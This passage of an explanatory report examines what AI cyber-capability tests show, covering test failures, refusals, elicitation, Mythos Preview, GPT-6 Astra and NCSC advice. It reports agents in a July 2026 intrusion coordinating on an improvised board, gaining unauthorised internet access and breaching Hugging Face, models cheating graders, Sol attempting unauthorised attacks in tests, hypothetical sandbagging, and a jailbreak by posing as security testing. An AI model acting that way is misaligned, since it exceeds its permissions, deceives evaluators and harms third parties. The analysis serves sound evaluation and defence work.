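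If any of these conditions is false, a dangerous model could fail the test. Evaluators can calculate whether there were enough runs. Ten failures in a row, for example, are still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%. Checking the other conditions requires evidence beyond the score.

### Attacks that take a different route

A model's failure at one task is no evidence about whether it can carry out an attack that doesn't require that task. Goemans and colleagues reduce this problem by testing the least demanding harmful attacks first, but evaluators can only test attacks they have thought of. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, expect attacks to become harder to anticipate as models improve. The two researchers, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of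 advanced AI, point out that models learn from very different material than people do, so a model may find ways of causing harm that no specialist would think to test.

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face shows that an agent can fail its assigned task and still be dangerous. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many of the agents involved were stuck on *ExploitGym* tasks. They exchanged notes on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents could not write the exploits those tasks called for, but they found other flaws and used them to break into Hugging Face.

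### Tests that are harder than they look

A test can be easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. For example, a model may start inside the network but have no internet access. Evaluators then have to judge which difference matters more. A useful check is to give the test to people who can carry out the real attack. If some of them fail, a model capable of the attack could fail too.

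Some tasks may also be impossible. OpenAI says some *ExploitGym* tasks may have no known solution, and 198 tasks, or 22% of the original set, are unsolved. Failing one of these unsolved tasks is poor evidence about a model's ability until some model or person has solved it.

### Help that falls short of an attacker's

Barnett and Thiergart argue that a test can rule out misuse only if the evaluators are better than attackers at finding a model's dangerous abilities. They think this is possible in principle but extremely unlikely in the evaluations of 2024. Evaluators do have some advantages. They may get a version of the model that its developer has not trained to refuse, or permission to train it further on the dangerous task.

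Those advantages disappear if an attacker obtains the model's weights, so a safety case that relies on them also relies on the developer's security. Evaluators can probably do better than an amateur attacker, but they may not match a state agency, and they can't easily find out because governments keep such abilities secret.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber, released in August 2026, to be better at developing exploits and at advanced security research. It outperformed the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of turning known flaws into working exploits, so a failure by Sol would not have shown that the further-trained version would fail too. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes GPT-5.6-Cyber as a more permissive version of Sol for vetted defenders, so some of the improvement may come from fewer refusals rather than greater skill.

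### Refusals counted as inability

A test of a model's public version measures its willingness and ability together. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the models' safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests and Sol refused 59%. If evaluators count refusals as failures, the more capable model could score lower.

Suppose that a test triggers refusals at those rates, and that Sol would solve half of the tasks it attempts and Astra 90%:

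| Model | Tasks attempted | Solved when attempted (invented) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 50% | 21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | 90% | 8% |

Astra would look less than half as capable as Sol. Real test tasks would produce different refusal rates, because OpenAI measured its rates on requests designed to get past the safeguards. But ordinary security work can also trigger refusals. Axios reports that many defenders have encountered high refusal rates across the leading models.

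The low score would still show roughly what an ordinary user could get from the model while the safeguards held. It would not support an inability argument, which has to hold even without safeguards.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart describe a hypothetical model that recognises a test of its hacking ability and performs badly to hide that ability. Its developer would then give the model weaker protection than it needs. Further training on the task might force such a model to show its ability, but only where people have examples to train it on, and they would have none for an attack method that only the model had discovered.

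Shanghai AI Lab tested for deliberate underperformance in 2025 as part of its tests of deception and scheming. It placed most models in its green zone, for models fit for routine release with monitoring, and certain reasoning models in its yellow zone, which calls for stronger safeguards. The overall rating also covers a test of dishonesty under pressure, so a yellow rating does not establish that a model underperformed on purpose. Newer models have since replaced all the tested models at the frontier.

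Indirect evidence from cyber tests of OpenAI's 2026 models mostly suggests that the models were not failing on purpose to hide their ability. OpenAI found that the agents in the July incident rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible, and often reasoned about how to satisfy the grading program. Some kept going for days after they had obtained the right answer by cheating, because they believed the grader would also check their method. These tests measured hacking ability, so a model trying to conceal that ability would have had the most reason to fail them.

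METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. A model that breaks rules to raise its score is probably not trying to lower it. But METR's tasks were general software work, and a model could try hard on most tests while deliberately underperforming on the few it recognised as tests of dangerous abilities.

METR also had access to Sol's unedited reasoning and to a "railfree" version, evidently one without the usual safeguards. This access makes it easier to tell whether a model can't do a task or won't. But AISI found that models' written reasoning often gave no sign of cheating, and it might show just as little when a model hides its ability. So far, weak elicitation and refusals are much better documented as causes of misleading failures than deliberate underperformance is.

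### The argument that tests give only lower bounds

Barnett and Thiergart make a more general objection to reading failure as inability. Completing a task shows that a model can do at least that much, but they argue that failing one does not set an upper bound on its ability, because nobody can reliably tell whether evaluators have drawn out everything a model can do.

The main example is the Project Zero scaffold, which raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on a Meta security test from 5% to 100%. With the scaffold, the model reached 71% even with a single attempt per task.

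Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests of separate skills can miss what a model could learn during an attack. A language model can pick up a method from examples or documents it is given, without further training. A model that narrowly fails every test of a component skill might therefore learn the missing skills during the attack. They conclude that a failure is not, on its own, strong evidence that an ability is absent, and that more thorough testing of the same kind cannot fix this.

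Their argument is weaker for misuse than for a model acting on its own. For misuse, evaluators only need to know what people can get out of the model. A model pursuing its own aims might use abilities that no evaluator or attacker had drawn out.

Someone can accept nearly all of this and still act on a failure. A decision to release a model requires only a result that would be much less likely if the model were dangerous, not proof of inability, so the test's catch rate matters a great deal. The GPT-4 Turbo case shows how low that rate can be when evaluators make little effort at elicitation, but it does not show that a well-run test would miss as much.

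How far a model falls short also matters. A model that falls just short on professional-level tasks, with one short attempt at each, might pass with a better scaffold. One that fails the easiest tasks even with hints, good tools, a large token budget and many attempts would have to improve far more before it could complete a real attack.

Results on harmless tasks can strengthen the case that a model failed a cyber test because it lacked ability. In Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 tests, two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, solved none of the 40 Cybench tasks. Even with five attempts at each question, they correctly answered 4.9% and 6.7% of GAIA, a test of everyday assistant work such as web research and handling files. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 61.2% correctly. A model has no obvious reason to refuse GAIA questions or to conceal dangerous skills when answering them, so the small models'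 low scores suggest that they really were poor at planning and using tools.

### Why the conclusion needs an expiry date

Even a wide margin supports a decision only for a limited time, because attackers find better ways to use existing models and developers release new ones. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that tests can reliably warn of future dangerous abilities. The milder ability that developers hope to see first may appear at the same time as the dangerous one, or so shortly before it that no test falls in between.

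AISI's figures on time horizons give a rough idea of how long a margin might last. Suppose a developer's best model can reliably complete tasks only a tenth as long as the attack the developer fears. If horizons double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, new models would close that gap in about 16 months. But the gap could be smaller than it appears if the developer tested with a small token budget. For one recent model, a larger budget alone raised the horizon sixfold. With a similar increase here, the true gap would be only 1.7-fold, and new models would close it in about three and a half months.

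These numbers are only illustrative, and the strongest models have improved faster than AISI's trend predicted. But the example shows why a developer that spends less on elicitation has to retest sooner. Retesting helps less with open-weight models, because the developer can't recall them if a better scaffold makes them dangerous. Their margin has to cover improvements in elicitation for as long as people may use them.

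### Past negative findings

Some published failures understated what the tested model could do. Others were accurate, but newer models soon made them a poor guide to AI capabilities.

| Negative finding | What happened next | Was it wrong about the model tested? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of flaws | The same model reached 71% in one attempt and 100% in several | Yes |
| No model solved more than 25% of Cybench (July 2025) | Claude Mythos Preview solved 100% by April 2026 | Probably for some models, but later scores do not prove it |
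| An early Mythos Preview version failed Cooling Tower (April 2026) | A later version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts | Not shown, because the version had changed |
| GPT-5.5 failed an industrial-control range (by May 1, 2026) | The later Mythos Preview version solved Cooling Tower within weeks | Not shown |
| GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets (September 2026) | It solved Zero Energy in every finished run (December 2026) | Not shown, because the targets differ |
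| GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy (December 2026) | Both Astra models solved it in the same study | Not shown |

Shanghai AI Lab wrote in July 2025 that its results suggested "a clear performance ceiling" in models' ability to solve CTF tasks. Nearly all the tasks that its agents solved had taken the fastest human team less than 11 minutes, but they also solved one that had taken 42 minutes and another that had taken 132. The lab noted that these two solves might be an early sign of models breaking through the ceiling.

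The test conditions probably understated what the models could do. Each model had one run per task and could exchange at most 30 messages with its environment. The lab also ran Claude Sonnet 4 only with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Qwen3 32B solved two of the 40 tasks without such reasoning and seven with it, so a test without it would have missed most of what the model could do.

An earlier result supports the same conclusion. In the 2024 test by US AISI and UK AISI, OpenAI's o1 had already solved enough Cybench tasks in ten attempts to trigger Shanghai AI Lab's alarm. This shows that 25% was not the limit for models available at the time. It does not show that the lab's scores for other models were wrong, because the lab did not test o1. Nine months after the lab's report, Mythos Preview got a perfect score, so the ceiling was no longer relevant to the strongest models either.

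The failures on Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, were reassuring for an even shorter time. *AISI Evaluates OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a summary dated May 1, noted that GPT-5.5 had not solved it. Within weeks, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a new version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. That result doesn't contradict the finding about GPT-5.5, but it shows that one leading model's failure can be weak evidence about what another model, or even a later version released under the same name, can do.

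The findings on GPT-6 Astra are easy to misread because "hardened" has no agreed meaning. In September, Irregular found that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Irregular had tested it on current software and devices, whereas Zero Energy is a simulated network with some protections missing and an accidental head start, so the two results can both be right. The same month, Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, reported that Astra had found exploitable zero-days in browser and operating-system targets. Irregular's finding therefore does not show that well-protected products were safe from Astra.

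### GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy and in the July intrusion

Sol's failure on Zero Energy meets several of the conditions for a meaningful result, because AISI had switched off the safeguards, a route existed and Sol had a head start. The main weakness is elicitation, as AISI acknowledges. Chance could also have played a part. If AISI gave Sol 12 attempts, as it did GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 failures would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 22%.

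Sol's failure was already out of date as a guide to what the best models could do when AISI published it. Even AISI had misjudged how long the range would remain unsolved. Constantin quotes its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

Sol had also taken part in a real intrusion, the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that an unreleased research model, comparable in scale to Sol, was mainly responsible. Sol agents played a smaller part, reproducing an exploit and copying some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

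Both facts can be true because the two situations demanded different things of the model:

| | Zero Energy | July intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| What Sol had to do | Complete the whole attack | Contribute to an attack led by another model |
| Help from other agents | None reported | Shared discoveries and divided work across many separate runs |
| Internet access | None | Obtained without permission |
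| Login details | None at the start | Agents found some exposed online |
| Choice of target | One small simulated network | Any system the agents could reach |

Reproducing an exploit takes less skill than discovering it, so the incident does not show that Sol could have broken into Hugging Face on its own. The failure on Zero Energy also does not show that Sol would be harmless if used by an attacker who already had an exploit, a stolen password or a stronger model to work alongside it.

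Other tests also show that Sol had serious offensive abilities. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports low success rates on its *FrontierCyber* tasks, but Sol found several zero-days in widely used software and mobile devices while attempting them. GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe of these flaws, so Irregular did not regard the discoveries as evidence of a new level of ability.

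OpenAI rated Sol High for cyber capability but not Critical. Sol's failure on Zero Energy is consistent with that rating but would not have supported a lower one, because a model that cannot complete a whole attack can still remove an obstacle for someone partway through one.

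## What a success establishes

GPT-6.2 Astra took over the research systems in AISI's Zero Energy range in all 12 of its runs. A result like this can lead people to make three different claims:

1. The model completed this task under these conditions.
2. The model can attack real targets.
3. Releasing the model raises the harm to be expected from cyberattacks.

Once evaluators have checked the runs for cheating and faults, the test itself supports the first claim. The other two concern things the test left out, so they need further evidence:

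| Further evidence | Question to answer | GPT-6.2 Astra in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defended targets | Does the model succeed when defenders respond to alarms? | Unknown, because nobody responded on Zero Energy |
| Reliability | How often does it succeed on a new target? | 12 of 12, but all on one network |
| Cost | Is it cheaper than an attacker's other options? | A median of $168 in model use per success |
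| Safeguards | Can an attacker get the same performance from the released version? | Unknown, because AISI switched off the cyber safeguards |
| Adoption | Do attackers choose to use it? | Too early to tell, because OpenAI released it in November |
| Defenders' gains | Do defenders fix flaws faster than attackers exploit them? | The range does not measure this |

Evidence on defended targets and reliability mainly helps assess the second claim, and evidence on safeguards, adoption and defenders' gains mainly helps assess the third. Cost matters for both. A model that can attack real companies may still add little harm, because its safeguards hold or because attackers already have something as good. A model may also add considerable harm by helping people who can complete an attack, even if it never completes one alone.

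### Why a capability score is only part of a risk estimate

In 2025, Lukošiūtė and Swanda objected to the way many papers on cyber tests treat a completed task as direct evidence of risk. Risk assessors in other fields ask what could go wrong, how often it is likely to happen and how bad the consequences would be. Evaluators answer the first question when they choose a capability to test. A score helps answer the second, since attackers are more likely to use a model that works reliably, but not the third.

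According to Lukošiūtė and Swanda, attackers are more likely to adopt a model if it:

- makes their existing operations much cheaper
- lets them attack many more victims at once
- requires little technical skill
- helps them evade defences, or at least does not make them easier to detect

The severity of the harm depends on who adopts the model, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and how many people become attackers because of it.

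Lukošiūtė and Swanda use phishing as an example. Language models can write fluent messages at almost no cost, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that counts phishing attacks, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a free domain-name service. If that closure affected phishing more than language models did, writing the messages was probably not the bottleneck.

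Phishing tests may also have measured the wrong skill. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite an argument by Cormac Herley that scammers make their messages implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, a model that writes convincing messages may be less useful to a scammer than its score suggests.

The phishing figures show that a new capability can exist without a visible rise in attacks. They are weaker evidence that the capability had no effect, because a count of attacks does not show whether the attacks became more successful. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also acknowledge that attackers may have been slow to adopt the new tools. They rated the risk from chatbots that assist attackers as moderate, but that rating does not apply to agents that carry out much of an attack themselves.

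Some researchers recommend that evaluators model attackers' behaviour more realistically and measure costs as well as success. At least one AI developer, Magic, has included cost in its threshold. One of its criteria is a tenfold reduction in the cost for a malicious expert to discover new zero-days or break into critical infrastructure. To check this criterion, evaluators need to know what attackers pay now, which few cyber tests measure.

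### Linking test results to risk with Bayesian networks

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, criticises many existing thresholds for relying on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios that are only weakly linked to real-world evidence. It proposes combining test scores with other evidence in a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities in which arrows show which quantities depend on which. The analyst gives each quantity a probability for every possible state of the quantities it depends on. The analyst then enters new evidence as it arrives, such as a test score or a report of an attack, and uses Bayes' theorem to update the rest of the network.

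A small invented network shows how this works. Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that a new model can attack well-defended companies. A model with that ability would pass their test 90% of the time, and a model without it would pass 30% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it has the ability becomes:

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 ÷ 0.42, or about 43%

The analysts also estimate a 50% chance that attackers would use a capable model within a year if anyone could get it, and a 10% chance if the developer restricted access. If attackers did use it, the estimated chance of a severe attack is 20%.

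| Situation | Model is capable | Attackers use it, if capable | Severe attack, if they use it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test, open access | 20% | 50% | 20% | 2.0% |
| After a pass, open access | 43% | 50% | 20% | 4.3% |
| After a pass, restricted access | 43% | 10% | 20% | 0.9% |

Passing the test roughly doubles the risk, while restricting access cuts it to a fifth. The access decision therefore affects the risk more than the test result does.

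The weakness is that nobody has good data for some of the network's inputs. If the chance of adoption under open access could be from 10% to 80%, the risk after a pass could be from 0.9% to 6.9%. A single figure of 4.3% would hide that uncertainty. The white paper acknowledges that Bayesian networks have important limitations and offers a method rather than a definitive threshold. Even with rough numbers, a network can help people who disagree about a model find out whether they disagree about its ability, the attackers or the damage.

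### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it reported successes on real software as well as on tests. It said the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. The oldest flaw the model had found was 27 years old.

Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available. According to a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the company first needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and it intended to try them on a less risky Opus model. Willison thought the risks were credible and that it was reasonable to delay the release to give trusted teams a head start.

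In the meantime, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their own software. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the main reasons for the restriction. In Anthropic's internal tests, the model could turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and combine these into a complete attack. That worried the company more than the model's ability to find flaws.

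In AISI's independent tests, the model completed The Last Ones and succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level CTF tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI concluded that the model could attack weakly defended networks, which is a limited form of the second claim.

Experts disagreed about how surprising these abilities were. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, told a US congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that the abilities followed a long-standing trend (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). In early 2025, researchers had predicted a score of 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, by early 2026. Mythos Preview scored 93%, which Meserole considered only slightly ahead of the forecast. AI systems had also been finding previously unknown flaws in real software since 2024.

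A week later, Epoch AI published a review of the public evidence that treats finding flaws and exploiting them separately. The review combined about fifteen cyber tests, most of which measure exploit development, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

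This does not necessarily contradict Meserole, whose examples concern software engineering and finding flaws. A model can be roughly on trend in both and well ahead of it in writing exploits.

Epoch AI was less sure about discovery, because no test of finding flaws in source code was still hard enough to separate the best models. It looked instead at flaws that 21 notable organisations had recorded publicly. The number rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so some of the increase could have come from spending more on the search. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money.

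Results from curl, a widely used and heavily audited program for transferring data, support that explanation. The project had reportedly used several AI scanners before it tried Mythos Preview, which found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The project's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model found problems at a more advanced level than earlier tools had. But curl is a single program, and an unusually clean one, so the model may have had little left to find.

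Anthropic's May 2026 update, *Project Glasswing*, reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison would be much stronger if both models had searched the same version of the code with the same budget.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in developing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws might come mostly from raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. Those improvements matter because people have to check what a model reports.

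### From reported flaws to repaired software

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The figures from its May update show how far a model's own report is from a safer program:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated as high or critical | 6,202 |
| Security firms or Anthropic then assessed | 1,752 |
| Proved to be real | 1,587 (90.6% of those assessed) |
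| Proved to be real and of high or critical severity | 1,094 (62.4% of those assessed) |
| Anthropic reported to maintainers as high or critical | 530 |
| Maintainers had fixed | 75 |

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move", rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic had withheld the details. He also thought it strange that maintainers had fixed so few of the flaws.

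Anthropic's explanation for the low number of fixes is plausible. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days they usually get before a flaw becomes public, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. A reported flaw can also be real without having been fixed, and nine in ten of the assessed reports were real. Schneier's complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. Anthropic has good reason not to publish details of unfixed flaws, but until it does, outsiders can't check the results or find out whether an older model would have found the same flaws.

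These figures also matter for the third claim, because the effect of finding a flaw depends on who finds it and how soon someone fixes it. A defender who finds and repairs a flaw removes an opportunity for attackers, but if the repair takes maintainers weeks, someone else with a similar model may find the flaw before it is fixed. Anthropic expects such models to eventually make software much safer, but considers the period of fast discovery and slow repair dangerous.

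### What attacks outside the tests confirm

Real attacks provide a check on test results that does not depend on an evaluator's task design. The Berkeley white paper describes two cases that Anthropic reported in 2025. In the first, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations in a month, demanding ransoms of up to $500,000. The agent broke into networks, collected passwords and wrote the ransom notes, but a person remained heavily involved in directing it.

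The second case, which Anthropic reported in November 2025, was an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group whose targets included government agencies and technology companies. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical operations by itself, including finding flaws, moving between machines and extracting data.

The human operators still made the most important decisions. Anthropic reports that they chose about 30 targets, set up the software that ran the attacks and stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each operation, for example to approve the move from gathering information to breaking in. They also had to check the model's output, because it sometimes included login details that did not work. They succeeded against only a few of the targets.

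The campaign confirmed that a capable attacker would adopt AI agents and could use them against real organisations. It also confirmed that safeguards could fail, since the operators got Claude to cooperate by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. It did not show that a model could run such a campaign alone. The share of operations the model carried out is a poor measure of whether it could, because one decision about whom to attack can matter more than hundreds of routine commands.

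The campaign took place months before any model had completed The Last Ones, so evaluators who waited for a model to finish a whole range by itself would have recognised the danger too late. In a real attack, people can supply the missing steps, as they did in the experiment by Yu and colleagues.

All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which saw how the attackers used its model but saw less of what they did elsewhere. Other developers have reported misuse too. Meserole cites reports that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used advanced AI in several stages of their attacks. Meserole expects small operators in sectors such as water and healthcare to be especially exposed, because automation makes it worthwhile to attack targets that skilled attackers would once have ignored.

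*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta accidentally reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. Some real systems are therefore easier to break into than the ranges that evaluators build, so success in a simplified test can be more relevant to real targets than the simplifications suggest.

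By the autumn of 2026, nobody had seen a large rise in attacks. Martin noted in September that software makers had issued fixes at record rates since June, with no comparable increase in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that this was still true six weeks later. Richard Horne, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), nevertheless warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in the coming months. He based the warning on attackers' new ability to find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a much larger scale, not on AI having produced new kinds of attack.

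The absence of a surge fits Lukošiūtė and Swanda's view that capability alone does not determine harm, but it has other possible explanations. Attackers may need time to adopt new tools, victims may not yet have noticed some attacks, and restrictions on the strongest models may have worked.

### Why developers may act before anyone has shown harm

If a developer restricts a dangerous model and this prevents attacks, there will be no attacks to prove the restriction was necessary. A rule that required evidence of harm first would therefore allow restrictions only after some people had been harmed. The Berkeley white paper similarly argues for identifying risk thresholds before harm appears on a large scale.

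Early calm is also weak evidence of safety. In the invented network above, the chance that the model is capable and that attackers use it is about 21% after a pass with open access. Suppose that such use would cause a noticeable rise in attacks within three months only 30% of the time. If three months pass without a rise, the chance falls only to about 16%:

(0.214 × 0.7) ÷ (0.214 × 0.7 + 0.786) = 0.16

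Evidence of harm is slow to appear for practical reasons too. Developers and researchers usually keep flaws secret while maintainers fix them, so Anthropic calls the number of disclosed flaws a lagging indicator of what models can do. Defenders also need time to prepare, and they have none if the warning arrives with the first attacks.

The argument is strongest when a developer can easily lift the restriction but could not easily undo a release. Suppose keeping a model back for three months costs $50 million and would prevent $1 billion in damage if the model turned out to be dangerous. The delay is worth its cost if the chance of danger is above 5%, which is far short of proof. Anthropic was able to widen access in October 2026, when it introduced three levels of access for security professionals, with fewer blocked requests than in ordinary use, according to its announcement page for *Project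 Glasswing* (2026).

This calculation leaves out the drawbacks of restrictions, which keep a useful tool from defenders who are not among the chosen partners. NCSC official Dave Chismon has warned that defenders already cannot use AI as freely as attackers can, and safeguards that obstruct legitimate security work make this worse. A developer also benefits commercially if people believe its model is too powerful to release, which is one reason to take Schneier's objection seriously. Acting on a test result before anyone has shown harm is easier to justify when outsiders such as AISI have also tested the model.

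A single company's restraint also has a limited effect. RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, argues that Mythos Preview belongs to a class of capabilities that is likely to spread, and cites work by OpenAI and by China's 360 Digital Security Group. If so, a restriction mostly gives defenders more time, and how much it reduces harm depends on how they use it.

### OpenAI's Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra

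On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber capability. OpenAI based this conclusion on automated tests, on which Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and on expert-led assessments. In those assessments, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into complete attacks.

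These results are evidence for the second claim as well as the first, because the targets were real products. Getting from the results to the rating still required judgement, because part of OpenAI's definition refers to working exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems", and the announcement describes successes on only a few. OpenAI did not have to show that anyone had used Astra to cause harm, because its threshold is about what a model can do.

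Because of the rating, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and its release while it strengthened and tested its safeguards. At first it gave only a small group of testers access for advanced security work, and it planned a wider programme for defenders, Daybreak Blue. OpenAI expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work. It concluded that they reduced the risk of severe harm enough to permit a release.

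OpenAI therefore accepted the second claim about Astra but argued against the third. The published exploit scores come from the version with Daybreak Blue access, so they do not show what an ordinary user could achieve. Judging the risk from the public version would require knowing how often attackers get around its safeguards.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack systems without being told to. After the intrusion at Hugging Face, it built a test from the hardest *ExploitGym* tasks, in which a model could try to break into the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned work. Sol tried in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. A high capability score cannot predict this difference, because Astra is the more capable model and behaved better. But the result covers only one kind of opportunity for unauthorised action, in a simulated setting, and OpenAI still monitors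 Astra for such actions.

### The NCSC's advice after Zero Energy

The NCSC can tell organisations how to prepare, though it can't restrict a company's model. It issued *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on December 1, the day AISI published its Zero Energy results.

*NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (KBY Technologies, 2026), published on an IT news site, reports that the NCSC warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. The NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that do not meet its security standards. It also thought that defenders could probably detect such attacks, which helps only if they respond in time.

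From this cautious reading, the NCSC drew firm recommendations:

- disconnect from the internet anything that does not need to be there
- install fixes on internet-facing systems within hours rather than days
- replace or remove old systems that nobody can monitor or update
- use passkeys, or a second login check where passkeys are not available

It also advised that any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

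The NCSC did not need to establish the third claim to justify this advice. As it acknowledged, none of the measures is new, and they also protect against human attackers. An organisation that follows them will waste little if the threat from AI turns out to be smaller than expected. A measure with high costs and no other benefit would need stronger evidence.

### The assessment of Kimi K3

AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model whose developer planned to publish its weights. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

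A large gap of this kind is reassuring for a model that runs on its developer's servers, because attackers would gain more from the stronger models if they could get access to them. The comparison is less useful for an open-weight model, because safeguards and restrictions on the strongest American models may keep attackers from using their full abilities. It is better to compare an open-weight model with those attackers can already run freely. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 got further on average than GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that was already available.

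Kimi K3's one complete attack in ten attempts matters more because an attacker with a copy of the weights can keep trying. The model's true success rate is uncertain. If it were 10% and each attempt cost $46, AISI's estimate for GLM-5.2, a success on a similar, weakly defended network would cost about $460 on average.

AISI and CAISI published their findings while the developer, Moonshot AI, could still change its mind about releasing the weights. Defenders can also learn from an early assessment what attackers will soon be able to use.

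In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. By November, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Claude Mythos 5 on some of AISI's newer ranges, although neither model completed AISI's hardest range. The NCSC expects that during 2027 open-weight models will match the abilities seen on Zero Energy. Limiting access to a model such as Astra may therefore protect other organisations for only a matter of months.
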